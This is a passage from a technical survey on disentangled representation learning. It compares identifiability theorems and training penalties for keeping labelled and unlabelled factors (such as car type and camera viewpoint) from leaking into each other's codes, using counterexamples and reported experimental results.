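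In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that the $d$ factors $z$ are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the $k$ labels, which they call tasks, are $y = \Gamma z + \text{noise}$. For yes-or-no labels, $\Gamma z$ determines the probabilities instead. The model predicts the labels linearly from a code whose coordinates must be independent.

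This recovers every factor up to order and scale if there are as many tasks as factors and $\Gamma$ is invertible. For numerical labels, the best prediction is $\Gamma z$, so the code must be a linear mixture of the true factors, which linear ICA can then separate.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove a result for a single task, under much stronger assumptions. All the factors must have the same distribution after they are rescaled by their effects on the label. The log-density of that distribution must be a polynomial whose degree grows at least in proportion to the number of factors. The encoder must also come from a restricted class. The proof shows that the map from the true factors to the code must preserve many norms. In two dimensions, for example, a map that preserves both $|u_1|+|u_2|$ and $u_1^2+u_2^2$ can only swap the coordinates or change their signs.

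In experiments with 16, 24 and 50 factors, linear ICA was applied to the last hidden layer of an ordinary trained predictor. For numerical labels, this recovered the factors much better than the predictor alone, even with half as many tasks as factors. For yes-or-no labels, the gains were smaller, and there were none with 50 factors.

This method can use fewer labels than factors, but both theorems require every factor to affect at least one task, so it doesn't recover factors that no label reflects. If the only label is car type, which doesn't depend on the viewpoint, the viewpoint's coefficient is zero and neither theorem applies. Adding labels that the viewpoint affects, such as how much of the number plate is visible, could rule out leakage in both directions.

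### Pairs of photographs that share a car

Szabó and colleagues proved that pairs of photographs of the same car leave the viewpoint code ambiguous. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove that such pairs can isolate the car code. In their model, the two photographs are $x = f(v,c)$ and $x' = f(v',c)$. They share the factors $c$, called content, and differ in some or all of the factors $v$, called style. The factors don't have to be independent, so the car may influence how people photograph it.

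The theorem requires a smooth, invertible $f$ with a smooth inverse, and a density that is positive almost everywhere. Every style factor must have some chance of changing, though not necessarily on its own, and its new value must be able to land anywhere in a small region around the old one. The number of content factors must be known. The encoder $s$ maps each photograph to that many numbers between 0 and 1, and minimises

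$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(x)-s(x')\rVert^2 - H\big(s(x)\big).$$

The first term makes the two codes equal. The entropy $H$ is highest when the codes are spread evenly, which prevents the encoder from giving every photograph the same code. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies $s(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible $h$. This is block-identifiability:

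1. A perfect encoder exists. It computes the true $c$ and spreads it evenly using percentiles, as in Darmois's construction. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must also give both photographs the same code and spread the codes evenly.
2. Suppose that the code changed with the viewpoint at some point. Because everything is smooth, it would also change throughout a small region around that point. Some pairs have both viewpoints in that region, and their codes would differ, which contradicts the first step.
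3. The code therefore depends only on $c$. Since it has as many dimensions as $c$ and fills them evenly, $h$ must be invertible.

Contrastive learning, a common way to train image encoders, approximates this objective by pulling the codes of a pair together and pushing the codes of unrelated images apart.

This keeps the viewpoint from leaking into the supervised subspace. Information about the car can still leak into the residual subspace, because the objective doesn't involve $r$. For example, an encoder could output the car traits followed by the viewpoint rotated by an angle that depends on the car. It would be invertible and give both photographs the same car code, but its residual subspace would still carry information about the car.

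The theorem separates the factors that the two members of a pair share from those that differ between them. The shared factors may not match what the label covers. Two photographs of the same van share its paint colour, so colour belongs in $s$ even if the label is only "van". Keeping colour out of $s$ would require pairing photographs of vans of different colours.

In a simulation with five content and five style factors, the code explained at least 98% of the variance in content in every setting. It explained only 7% of the variance in style when all the factors were independent, but 80% when content influenced style. The 80% is consistent with the theorem, because a code that contains only content can still predict any style factor that depends on content.

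The results for realistic image edits matched the theory less well. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered seven classes of object and created pairs by cropping or recolouring the images. With small crops alone, the code captured the background colour almost perfectly, but predicting the class from it scored only 0.14, about the same as guessing. Adding colour distortion raised the class score to 1.00. Both kinds of edit are supposed to leave the class unchanged, so the theory suggests the code should contain the class in both cases. They conclude that it can be hard to design edits that leave specific factors unchanged, and that the class can be predicted well only when the edits vary all the other factors.

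### Several views and different kinds of data

In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) extend the theorem to any number of views, each of which may depend on only some of the factors. They prove that the factors common to any group of views form an identifiable block, and that one encoder per view can learn all these blocks at once. If two blocks are identifiable, so is their intersection.

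Pairing photographs on both factors, which Shu and colleagues call match pairing, gives a direct way to clean the viewpoint code. For example, we could photograph a van from one camera position, the same van from another position, and a hatchback from the first position. The first two photographs share the car and determine $s$, while the first and third share the viewpoint and determine $r$. A mirrored code fails because it would give the first and third photographs different viewpoint codes. The fixed camera position links views of different cars, which type labels don't do.

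Collecting such photographs takes a controlled studio, so getting $r$ from the same-car pairs alone would be convenient. Yao and colleagues state that this is possible if the unshared block is independent of the shared one. *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (2021) gives a related theorem for two views, with an extra constraint for recovering the part private to each view.

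Making the code independent of the car is enough if the viewpoint is a single number. For each car, the code must then follow the viewpoint's percentile, counted from either the lowest or the highest value, and a smooth encoder can't switch between the two for similar cars. If the viewpoint is two numbers, the car-dependent rotation is still possible despite independence, so Yao and colleagues' result needs a further condition.

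*Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (2023) proves that more specific pairs make it possible to recover the content and each style factor separately. It uses a separate set of pairs for each style factor, in which that factor and the content stay fixed while the other style factors can change. For the cars, one set of pairs would keep the camera's height fixed and another its sideways position. Each viewpoint code would then describe only one number, so no rotation within a code could mix the two.

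The two views can also be different kinds of data. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that contrastive learning recovers the shared block from pairs such as images and captions, where each kind of data has its own generating process and some factors the other lacks. For example, if car advertisements describe the car but never the camera angle, training on photographs paired with their advertisements keeps the camera angle out of $s$. If some advertisements mention a "front view", the camera angle may count as shared.

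Yao and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain results from multi-task learning. Both Lachapelle and colleagues and Fumero and colleagues train one encoder for many classification tasks and let each classifier use only a few coordinates. In Yao and colleagues' explanation, images of the same class act as views that share the information relevant to the task. The identifiability theory for those multi-task methods covers only independent factors, but Yao and colleagues' theorem for the shared block does not require independence.

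### Pairs with unknown shared factors

Two frames from a video usually share most of their factors, but nobody records which. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can be enough to separate the factors. They assume $d$ independent, continuous factors, of which exactly $k$, chosen at random, get new values in the second image. The learner knows $k$ but not which factors changed. For every factor $i$, there must also be some chance that $i$ is the only factor left unchanged in both of two random pairs. Every model that fits the pairs then recovers each factor separately, up to order and an invertible change of scale.

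As stated, the last condition is demanding. Each pair keeps $d-k$ factors unchanged, so any two pairs share at least $d-2k$ unchanged factors. They can share exactly one only if $k$ is at least $(d-1)/2$. With nine factors, at least four must change in every pair, which doesn't fit well with the paper's motivation that natural changes usually affect only a few factors.

In practice, Locatello and colleagues estimate which coordinates each pair of images shares. They measure the distance between the encoder's distributions for the two images in each coordinate, treat a coordinate as shared if its distance is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest distances, and average the two distributions in the shared coordinates. Across more than 15,000 models on five datasets, they found that this reliably produced disentangled codes. But on two visually complex datasets, Yao and colleagues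 measured disentanglement scores of only 0.11 and 0.09 out of 1 for this method and 0.42 and 0.30 for their own, so neither method came close to the separation that the theorems guarantee.

If the conditions hold, this method rules out leakage in both directions. For the cars, the pairs could be frames from a video that pans across a car park, and type labels would be needed only to identify which coordinates describe the car. But the theorem requires the factors to be independent, which the theorem for pairs with a known shared block does not.

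### Several domains without pairs

Pairs are often unavailable, but it may be easy to find data from several domains, such as websites that sell the same mix of cars but photograph them differently. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of data. It assumes that some factors have the same distribution in every domain, that the distributions of the other $n_s$ factors change between domains, and that all the factors are independent within each domain.

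For the $n_s$ changing factors, Kong and colleagues need $2n_s+1$ domains that differ enough. If two of ten factors describe the camera, that means five websites, whereas the iVAE needs 21. The car factors cancel in the log ratio between two websites, leaving only the camera factors. In any model that fits, this ratio is a sum of terms that each depend on one learned camera coordinate, so its mixed second derivative with respect to any two different coordinates is zero. Four independent comparisons give enough equations to show that each true camera factor depends on a single learned camera coordinate and on no learned car coordinate. The viewpoint code therefore contains nothing about the car, which excludes leakage into the residual subspace.

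Kong and colleagues also state that the car factors are identifiable as a block. This result requires domain variability, which means that if a set of factor combinations has positive probability in every domain and isn't defined by the car alone, its probability must differ between at least two domains.

No collection of domains can satisfy this condition as written. A counterexample is the set of all photographs that show either a shorter-than-median car from below a certain height or a longer-than-median car from above it. This set isn't defined by the car alone, yet it contains exactly half the photographs on every website, however the cameras differ, because the car is independent of the camera.

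Without the condition, the conclusion can fail. If the car's length and width are independent standard Gaussians, a rival model can rotate them by an angle that depends on the camera's height. This model fits the data from every website, and its viewpoint code carries no information about the car, but its car code changes with the camera's height. This matches Yi and colleagues' finding that a model can recode the unshifted part arbitrarily.

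In a simulation with two invariant and two changing factors, the correlation with the true changing factors rose from 0.67 with three domains to 0.80 with five and 0.91 with nine. The share of variance explained for the invariant block rose from 0.59 to 0.85. The invariant factors were standard Gaussians, the case where the rotation is possible. Partial mixing of the invariant block may explain why its score stayed below 1 even with nine domains, but so could imperfect training.

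### When two domains can be enough

Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, reduce the number of domains to two and assume only that the content block is independent of the style block, rather than that every factor is independent. They state that an encoder recovers both blocks if it is injective, gives the content code the same distribution in every domain, and makes the content and style codes independent within each domain.

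The proof uses the same domain-variability condition, and the rotated car code satisfies all three constraints. So the theorem doesn't establish that two domains are enough in general. Type labels can partly make up for this, because a supervised code that equals the label can't also encode the viewpoint.

Suppose $s$ is the type label and the viewpoint is a single angle. On two websites, the angle is independent of type and roughly normal with the same spread, but its average is 20 degrees on website A and $-10$ degrees on website B. For each type, a smooth and invertible viewpoint code must either rise or fall with the angle. If it rises for vans and falls for hatchbacks, it can have the same distribution for both types on website A only by mirroring the angles around 20 degrees. On website B, it would have to mirror them around $-10$ degrees. No single code can do both, which rules out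 the mirrored viewpoint, so two websites are enough to exclude leakage in both directions.

When two numbers describe the camera position, two websites may no longer be enough. If the positions spread equally in all directions around each website's average, the code can flip the positions for just one car type across the line joining the two averages, without changing the distribution on either website.

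Shrestha and Fu also consider the case where the number of dimensions each block needs is unknown. If $r$ is too large, it can store the whole photograph while $s$ stays constant, which satisfies both distribution constraints. They therefore minimise the number of dimensions $r$ uses, to keep content out of it. This addresses leakage through spare capacity, but it does not rule out the rotated car code, which uses no extra dimensions.

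### Guarantees and remaining ambiguities

| Data needed | Guarantee for the cars | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| $nk+1$ websites that shift every factor (Khemakhem and colleagues) | Each factor separately, so no leakage either way | Order and scale; rotations if only Gaussian means shift |
| Websites that shift only the car traits (Yi and colleagues) | No viewpoint in the car code | The viewpoint code can vary with the car |
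| As many tasks as factors, with every factor affecting a task (Ahuja and colleagues) | Each factor separately | Order and scale |
| Pairs that share the car (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | No viewpoint in the car code | The viewpoint code can vary with the car |
| Pairs that share the car and pairs that share the viewpoint (Yao and colleagues) | Both blocks, so no leakage either way | Mixing within each block |
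| Pairs with unknown shared factors, $k$ known (Locatello and colleagues) | Each factor separately | Order and scale |
| $2n_s+1$ websites that shift only the viewpoint (Kong and colleagues) | No car traits in the viewpoint code | The car code can vary with the viewpoint |
| Type labels and two websites with different average angles | No leakage either way if the viewpoint is one number | Flips if the viewpoint is two numbers |

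## What assumptions about how data are generated make the separation provable?

Extra websites and matched photographs help because the wrong codes fit them badly. Without such data, we can assume something about how the factors produce the data and accept only codes that satisfy the assumption. Most of these assumptions concern the Jacobian, a table of how much each measurement changes when each factor changes slightly. For photographs, each column belongs to one factor and lists the resulting change in every pixel. Some assumptions require the columns to be orthogonal (at right angles to each other), and others require the table to be sparse (many of its entries are zero).

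### Two ways to rule out a rotation

Suppose camera height $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, and we record only two measurements. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives a code with the same distribution, so we can't rule it out from the data. The table shows how the rotation affects the Jacobian for four simple generators. In all four, the Jacobian columns for the true factors are orthogonal, so their dot product is zero before the rotation.

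| Measurements | Dot product of the columns after rotation | Nonzero entries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| $(3z_1,\; z_2)$ | 4 | 2, 4 |
| $(z_1,\; z_2)$ | 0 | 2, 4 |
| $(3z_1+z_2,\; 3z_1-z_2)$ | 8 | 4, 4 |
| $(z_1+z_2,\; z_1-z_2)$ | 0 | 4, 2 |

With the first generator, either assumption rules out the rotated code. With the second, only sparsity does. Orthogonality fails there because the two columns have the same length. Rotating orthogonal columns of lengths $a$ and $b$ by an angle $\theta$ gives a dot product of size $|(a^2-b^2)\sin\theta\cos\theta|$, which is zero when $a=b$. With the third generator, only orthogonality works. The sparsest code is wrong there, because another rotation leaves just three nonzero entries. With the fourth, neither assumption works, because the rotated code satisfies orthogonality and is sparser than the true one.

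### Orthogonal blocks

Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, come closest to the problem of a labelled block beside an unlabelled one. They study several websites that sell the same cars but photograph them differently. They assume differential independence, which means that small changes to the car and small changes to the viewpoint alter the pixels in orthogonal directions. The car and the viewpoint may be statistically dependent, and both may affect every pixel.

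Paint colour and background colour satisfy the condition if the car's outline is fixed, because they affect different pixels. Car length and camera distance probably violate it, since a longer car and a closer camera both make the car take up more of the picture.

According to the theorem, both blocks can be recovered, each up to an invertible change within the block. The first step of the proof uses differences between websites to obtain a clean car code, under the same domain-variability condition as Kong and colleagues. That condition can't hold as written. The counterexample in the previous section relied on car and camera being independent, but Lyapunov's convexity theorem gives a similar counterexample without that assumption, whenever the factors are continuous and the number of websites is finite.

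The second step doesn't use the websites. It assumes that the supervised code is already clean, so $s = \gamma(c)$ for car traits $c$, while the residual code may still depend on both blocks, $r = \delta(v,c)$. The true generator $f$ and the learned decoder $d$ produce the same photographs, so $f(v,c) = d(\gamma(c), \delta(v,c))$. Writing $J_v f$ for the columns of $f$'s Jacobian that belong to $v$, and so on, the chain rule gives

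$$J_v f = J_r d\; J_v\delta, \qquad J_c f = J_s d\; J_c\gamma + J_r d\; J_c\delta.$$

1. By the first equation, the learned and true viewpoint directions span the same space, provided that the code has the right number of dimensions and no direction is redundant.
2. Project the second equation onto that space. The left side vanishes because the true car directions are orthogonal to it. The term with $J_s d$ vanishes because training has made the learned directions orthogonal too.
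3. This leaves $J_r d\, J_c\delta = 0$, and therefore $J_c\delta = 0$. The residual code doesn't change with the car.

This step can therefore complete some of the partial guarantees from the previous section. With pairs of photographs that share a car, adding orthogonality removes the ambiguity in the viewpoint code, so pairs that share a viewpoint are no longer needed. It would likewise remove the ambiguity in the car code when only the viewpoint has been identified using websites.

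The argument needs car traits that vary continuously. No small change turns a van into a hatchback, so orthogonality does not constrain how their viewpoint codes correspond. If the label is a type with two values, the viewpoint code could still be mirrored for one type relative to the other.

Timilsina and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network with a penalty on overlap between the two sets of directions. On pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, the shared content was pose and the style was breed. They combined the pose from one picture with the breed from another and scored the results with FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better. Their model scored 7.1, against 10.5 for a model that assumes content and style are independent. On human faces, the scores were 12.9 and 24.6.

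FID doesn't measure leakage, though. The evidence for separation is a set of example pictures in which the breed stays the same while the pose changes. Without the penalty, one change of pose turned a tiger into a leopard. This suggests the penalty helps, but the paper's scores don't measure how often such errors occur.

### Orthogonal single factors

Simon and colleagues require every factor, not just every block, to have its own orthogonal direction. Besides the result for independent factors discussed earlier, they prove that dependent factors can each be recovered up to order and an invertible change of scale.

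Orthogonality alone doesn't make the separation provable. A decoder that copies its input has orthogonal columns, and with a flexible enough distribution of factors it can reproduce any data, with each measurement as its own "factor". Simon and colleagues therefore also require each factor to have a bounded range and every combination of values to be possible.

Their example is the position of a ball on a pitch, which we could describe by its distances along and across the pitch or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. Both descriptions have orthogonal columns. On a rectangular pitch, only the first allows all combinations of values, because in the second the range of possible distances from the point depends on the direction. On a curved section of a running track, only the second would allow them all.

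Even these two conditions leave other solutions. Let $x$ and $y$ be the ball's position along and across the pitch, each between 0 and 1, and define

$$u = x + 0.1\,\sin(\pi x)\cos(\pi y).$$

The second coordinate is a number assigned to each curve that crosses the lines of constant $u$ at right angles. The new coordinates have orthogonal columns and allow every combination, but they mix the old ones. For example, at $x = 0.5$, $u$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as the ball crosses the pitch.

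Simon and colleagues exclude such cases with a third condition, "no purely joint variation". If the relation between the directions in two generators stays constant when any one factor varies from some point, it must also stay constant when several vary together. In the example, the relation stays constant along each edge of the pitch but changes in the interior, so a model class that satisfies the condition can't contain both descriptions, though the condition doesn't determine which one to keep. The theorem depends heavily on this condition, which is much harder to interpret than orthogonality.

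Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on simulated data with three, six or nine factors, half of them with an orthogonality penalty. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with it did much better, and often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were dependent. The simulated generators had orthogonal columns and allowed all combinations, so the experiment tests the method when its main assumptions are true.

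In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues tested whether orthogonality explains the success of VAEs. They let the encoder of a β-VAE use a more flexible noise distribution, which removes the tendency towards orthogonal directions but keeps the pressure towards independent codes. Averaged over ten runs, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a set of simple shapes, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes. The drop on 3DShapes is large even though the original β-VAE varied a lot between runs. Four other scores also fell on both datasets. This supports the earlier evidence that the noise in the encoder matters more than the independent prior.

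### Factors that affect different measurements

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) gives a family of conditions for blocks of factors. Most of these conditions concern a factor's footprint, the set of measurements it affects.

| Condition on two blocks | Example that satisfies it | Example that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Their footprints don't overlap | Paint colour and background colour, with a fixed outline | Car length and viewpoint, which move the same edges |
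| No footprint in one block contains a footprint in the other | Two objects, one partly hiding the other | Paint colour and overall brightness |
| Every code that mixes the blocks has more nonzero entries | Two factors that share less than half of each footprint | The generator $(z_1+z_2,\; z_1-z_2)$ |
| The effect of one doesn't depend on the value of the other | The positions of two lamps, whose light adds up | Brightness and paint colour, which multiply |

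If the true generator and the learned decoder both satisfy the first or third condition, the code recovers the blocks up to their order and an invertible change within each block. The other two conditions need further assumptions. The last, for instance, also requires nonlinear effects, because a linear mixture is additive in any coordinates. None of the results requires statistical independence.

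The blocks must also be irreducible, meaning that no block can be split into parts that satisfy the same condition. If the background consisted of a sky colour and a road colour that affected different pixels, a model could group the sky with the car.

The same thing can happen when a model has only two subspaces for three or more irreducible blocks. The theorems then guarantee that each true block ends up whole in one subspace, but not which one. To apply them to a split model, the label must also make the model encode the car block in $s$, and $s$ must have no spare dimensions for another block. A coarse label is enough to get the whole car block into $s$ if the car traits form one irreducible block, because the model can't encode part of the block elsewhere.

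The third condition allows much more overlap than the first, but optimising it directly is impractical because it requires comparing the number of nonzero entries across all possible codes. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in the first version of *Mechanistic Independence*, instead trained an autoencoder with a simpler penalty on overlapping effects. This worked when the true footprints overlapped slightly, but as the overlap grew, training was more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. Even the code with the lowest penalty can fail to separate the blocks. If two blocks both have very large effects on one measurement, a code can lower the penalty by shrinking those effects while mixing the blocks slightly everywhere else.

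In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study what can be recovered when the footprints aren't different enough to separate every factor. Suppose one group of genes responds to infection and stress, and another to time and stress. Their theorem shows that stress, the shared factor, can be separated from infection and time, and that those two can be separated from each other. With more groups, each region of the Venn diagram of their factors can be recovered as a block. If every gene responds to all three factors, there is only one region, so the theorem doesn't separate any of them.

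The paper doesn't cover labels, but a numerical label could serve as one more measurement. Its footprint would contain only the labelled factors, so they would form their own region. This looks like the most natural way to adapt the result to a split representation, provided the theorem's other conditions still hold with the label included.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) requires only that no two factors have exactly the same footprint; one footprint may contain another. The method starts from a code that equals the true factors up to a rotation and searches for the rotation that leaves the fewest nonzero entries in the Jacobian. This recovers every factor up to order and sign.

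A second condition rules out effects that cancel. The two factors in the generator $(z_1+z_2,\; z_2)$ affect different sets of measurements, but its Jacobian has three nonzero entries both before and after the 45-degree rotation, so counting nonzero entries can't distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones. If the first measurement is $z_1+z_2^3$ instead, the effect of $z_2$ on it varies from point to point. No fixed mixture can then cancel that effect, and every mixed code has four nonzero entries.

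The method does rely on a form of paired data, because its starting code comes from a network that predicts the representation of one moment from that of another. The proof that this code is correct up to a rotation assumes Gaussian factors that change gradually over time. *DSReg* reports better recovery of individual factors, with no loss of predictive accuracy, on synthetic data and on trained image encoders. Since the method recovers single factors, a few labels would be enough to determine which of them belong in the supervised subspace.

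### Factors whose distribution has no symmetry

Wu excludes rotations by assuming that the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians with no symmetry. The mixture components act like the websites in the previous section, except that nobody records which component each example came from.

For example, suppose the two factors are car length and camera height. For vans, both are standard Gaussians. For hatchbacks, length has mean $-2$ and variance 4, while height has mean 1 and variance 1. The only linear map of the factors, with or without a shift, that preserves this mixture is the identity. But if the mean height for hatchbacks were 0, flipping the sign of the height would leave both components unchanged. The model could then swap high and low cameras, much as in the mirrored viewpoint.

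Two components are usually enough, whereas the iVAE needs more than $2n$ recorded values of its auxiliary variable for $n$ Gaussian factors. But the decoder must be piecewise linear and satisfy conditions that make its pieces distinguishable in the data. The result also covers only decoders with as many outputs as factors, so it excludes one that turns a few factors into thousands of pixels.

In general, Wu recovers the factors up to a single linear transformation and shift of the whole code. That isn't enough for a split representation, because a linear transformation can mix labelled factors with unlabelled ones. If the factors are independent within each component, as in the example, the only remaining ambiguities are order, scale and shift. Each factor then has its own coordinate, and labels can identify which coordinates belong in $s$.

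### Whether data can confirm the assumptions

A good fit can't confirm these assumptions. In Shu and colleagues' disc example, a generator that turns the disc by the labelled angle fits the labelled images exactly as well as one that doesn't turn it.

The Jacobian of the generator with the still disc has orthogonal columns and three nonzero entries. With the turning disc, the columns aren't orthogonal and there are seven nonzero entries. A method that looks for orthogonality or sparsity will therefore choose the still disc, whichever generator produced the data. This removes the leak if the true disc doesn't turn, but if it does, the method gets the residual code wrong and the mistake can't be detected from the data. Data can refute an assumption if no model that satisfies it fits, but a model that fits may still be wrong.

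*Diverse Dictionary Learning* acknowledges that assumptions of this kind can rarely be verified in practice, so it examines what can still be proved with fewer of them. Simon and colleagues instead treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a meaningful factor, not as a property to check in a dataset. This is consistent, and it may suit someone who wants convenient controls for editing images, but it is less helpful to a biologist who already knows which factors matter. For example, infection and time since infection may change many of the same genes in the same direction and still be distinct factors.

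Orthogonality also depends on the units of measurement. The columns of $(z_1+z_2,\; z_1-z_2)$ are orthogonal, but if we double the second measurement, their dot product becomes $-3$. Normalising gene counts or changing the contrast of an image can therefore create or destroy orthogonality without affecting the factors. Rescaling individual measurements doesn't change footprints, but combining them, for example with PCA, does.

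Researchers can partly check these assumptions if they can change one factor at a time, in a simulator or a laboratory, and compare the factors' effects. Biologists may also know that a treatment affects only certain genes. Both checks require knowledge from outside the dataset, and changing one factor at a time is hardest for factors that nobody has named.

### When orthogonality holds only approximately

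Small violations cause limited leakage, at least for orthogonal blocks. Timilsina and colleagues suppose that the true car and viewpoint directions can be up to an angle $\xi$ away from orthogonal, while the learned decoder is exactly orthogonal. If the car code is clean, the residual code satisfies

$$\lVert J_c r\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\sin\xi\;\lVert J_c f\rVert}{\sigma_{\min}(J_r d)}.$$

The left side measures how strongly the residual code responds to the car. On the right, $\lVert J_c f\rVert$ is the largest effect of the car, and $\sigma_{\min}(J_r d)$ the smallest effect of the residual code, on the data. The bound is therefore weakest when the unlabelled factors have little effect on the data.

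The linear example used earlier for sisPCA reaches this bound. The labelled factor $s$ changed the data in the direction $(1, 0)$ and the unlabelled factor $t$ in the direction $(1.8, 2.4)$. These are about 37 degrees away from orthogonal, so $\sin\xi = 0.6$. The bound is $0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.2$. An orthogonal decoder with a clean supervised code has to write the data as

$$x = (0.64,\,-0.48)\,s + (1.8,\,2.4)\,(t + 0.2s).$$

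The residual code is $t + 0.2s$, and about 4% of its variance comes from the labelled factor. If the effect of $t$ were a third as large, the residual code would be $t + 0.6s$, and 26% of its variance would come from the labelled factor. The orthogonality constraint causes this leak, because a decoder without it could have stored $s$ and $t$ separately.

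## Do training penalties keep the two kinds of factor apart?

Many practical methods add a penalty to the training objective instead of restricting the decoder. Most of these penalties act on leakage in only one direction.

### Training a classifier to find the leak

An adversarial penalty, such as the one in Slavutsky and colleagues' model, trains the encoder so that a classifier can't predict the labels from the residual code. *DisUnknown* (Xiang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a two-stage method that treats all the unlabelled factors as a single unknown factor.

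The first stage learns the residual code $r$:

1. The encoder turns a photograph into $r$, and a generator reconstructs the photograph from $r$ and the true label. To keep the error low, $r$ has to hold whatever the label doesn't provide.
2. The generator also combines $r$ with a random label, and a classifier tries to predict the true label from the resulting image. Only $r$ comes from the original photograph, so if the classifier succeeds, $r$ contains label information.
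3. The classifier minimises $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the true label. The encoder and generator minimise the reconstruction error, a KL term and a multiple of $-\frac{1-q}{q}\ln(1-p)$, where $q$ is that label's share of the data.

Having the encoder maximise $-\ln p$ would be simpler, but it is unstable. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that can only guess gives $p = 0.1$. Pushing $p$ down to 0.001 on a few images would raise $-\ln p$ from 2.3 to 6.9 on each, so training could concentrate on those images and ignore the rest. The same change in $p$ improves the loss in step 3 by less than 1.

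The classifier takes images as input because a classifier that takes $r$ directly is easy to defeat. If the encoder multiplies $r$ by an invertible matrix and the generator undoes the multiplication, the classifier has to learn again from scratch, although $r$ holds the same information. Using a random label also matters because when Xiang and colleagues used the average of all the label embeddings instead, the generator could produce malformed images, which kept the classifier from detecting any label information in $r$.

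The second stage freezes the encoder for $r$. It trains an encoder for each labelled factor and a new generator, which combines $r$ from one photograph with labelled codes from others. One loss compares the $r$ of the generated image with the $r$ given to the generator. If the encoder for $r$ could still change, it could satisfy this loss by giving every image the code zero.

The first stage therefore targets leakage into the residual subspace. The second targets the decoder's side of leakage into the supervised subspace. But it measures the unlabelled factor through $r$ itself, so a mirrored viewpoint code would satisfy it perfectly.

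To test the method, Xiang and colleagues left one of the three colours in Shapes3D unlabelled. They kept its code fixed, drew the labelled codes at random and generated 10,000 images. The unlabelled colour stayed the same in 100% of the images, whichever colour they left unlabelled. Without the method's first stage, distillation, it stayed the same in 63% of images for the floor, 56% for the wall and 69% for the object.

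This comparison is weak because the version without distillation received random noise in place of $r$, and no loss tied that noise to the unlabelled colour. The result shows that a generator doesn't automatically keep an unlabelled colour fixed, but not that distillation is the best way to learn $r$. The comparison with other methods is more informative. On handwritten digits, DisUnknown had a separation score of 0.978 out of 1, against 0.760 for the best other method. On rendered chairs, with the rotation unlabelled, it scored 0.404 against 0.284, which is still far from complete separation.

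### Limiting what the residual code can hold

Gabbay and colleagues add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to $r$ and penalise the squared size of $r$, instead of using a classifier to remove label information from it. The noise blurs small differences, so a code needs large values to carry much information, but large values increase the penalty. A coordinate with a mean square of $P$ can carry at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+P)$ bits, which is half a bit for $P=1$ and two bits for $P=15$. Encoding a floor colour with ten equally common values takes 3.3 bits. The generator already gets the colour from the supervised code, so storing it again in $r$ adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

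Gabbay and colleagues also start training without an encoder for $r$. Each training image has its own $r$, which starts at a random value, and gradient descent adjusts this value directly. A random value contains no information about the labels, whereas even an untrained encoder's output could be used to predict them. After learning $r$ for each image, they train an encoder to reproduce those values.

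In their test on Shapes3D, the three colours had 1,000 labels each, and the scale, shape and viewing angle had none. A linear classifier then tried to predict each colour from $r$. Lower accuracy means less leakage:

| Method | Floor colour | Wall colour | Object colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabbay and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| The same, without the limit on $r$ | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| LORD | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
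| Semi-supervised β-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Chance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The limit reduces leakage, but the LORD row shows that it isn't enough. LORD is an earlier method that uses the same kind of noise and size penalty on $r$, but it is designed for images that all have labels, and only about 0.2% did here. A capacity limit keeps label information out of $r$ only when that information is available elsewhere. LORD's supervised codes probably didn't supply the colours reliably, so $r$ had to store them.

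The factors were also less well separated on Cars3D. One labelled factor was the camera's angle around the car, which had 24 values. The classifier predicted it from $r$ with an accuracy of 0.28, compared with about 0.04 by chance. A nonlinear classifier might predict it more accurately.

A limit on $r$ does not stop unlabelled information from leaking into the supervised codes, and may encourage it by making that information easier to store there than in $r$. Instead, this method restricts the supervised codes with the penalty on undecided predictions described earlier.

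Biologists face a similar problem with single cells, whose gene activity reflects cell type, tissue and stage of development at once. *Disentanglement of single-cell data with biolord* (2024) uses this approach to separate a cell's known attributes from its unknown ones. *Semi-supervised disentangled representation learning for single-cell RNA sequencing data* notes that biolord can work with partial annotations, which is useful when experts have identified only some of the cells.

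### Penalising dependence between the codes

*Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) adds an independence penalty to a VAE by subtracting a multiple of multivariate HSIC from its objective. The user chooses which parts of the code should be independent of one another or of a recorded variable, such as a laboratory batch. If the recorded variable is a label, the penalty discourages it from leaking into the residual subspace. The penalty depends only on the encoder's parameters, so it doesn't directly constrain how the decoder responds to changes in the code.

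Other penalties use mutual information, which measures all kinds of dependence. For codes $s$ and $r$ it is

$$I(s;r) = H(s) + H(r) - H(s,r),$$

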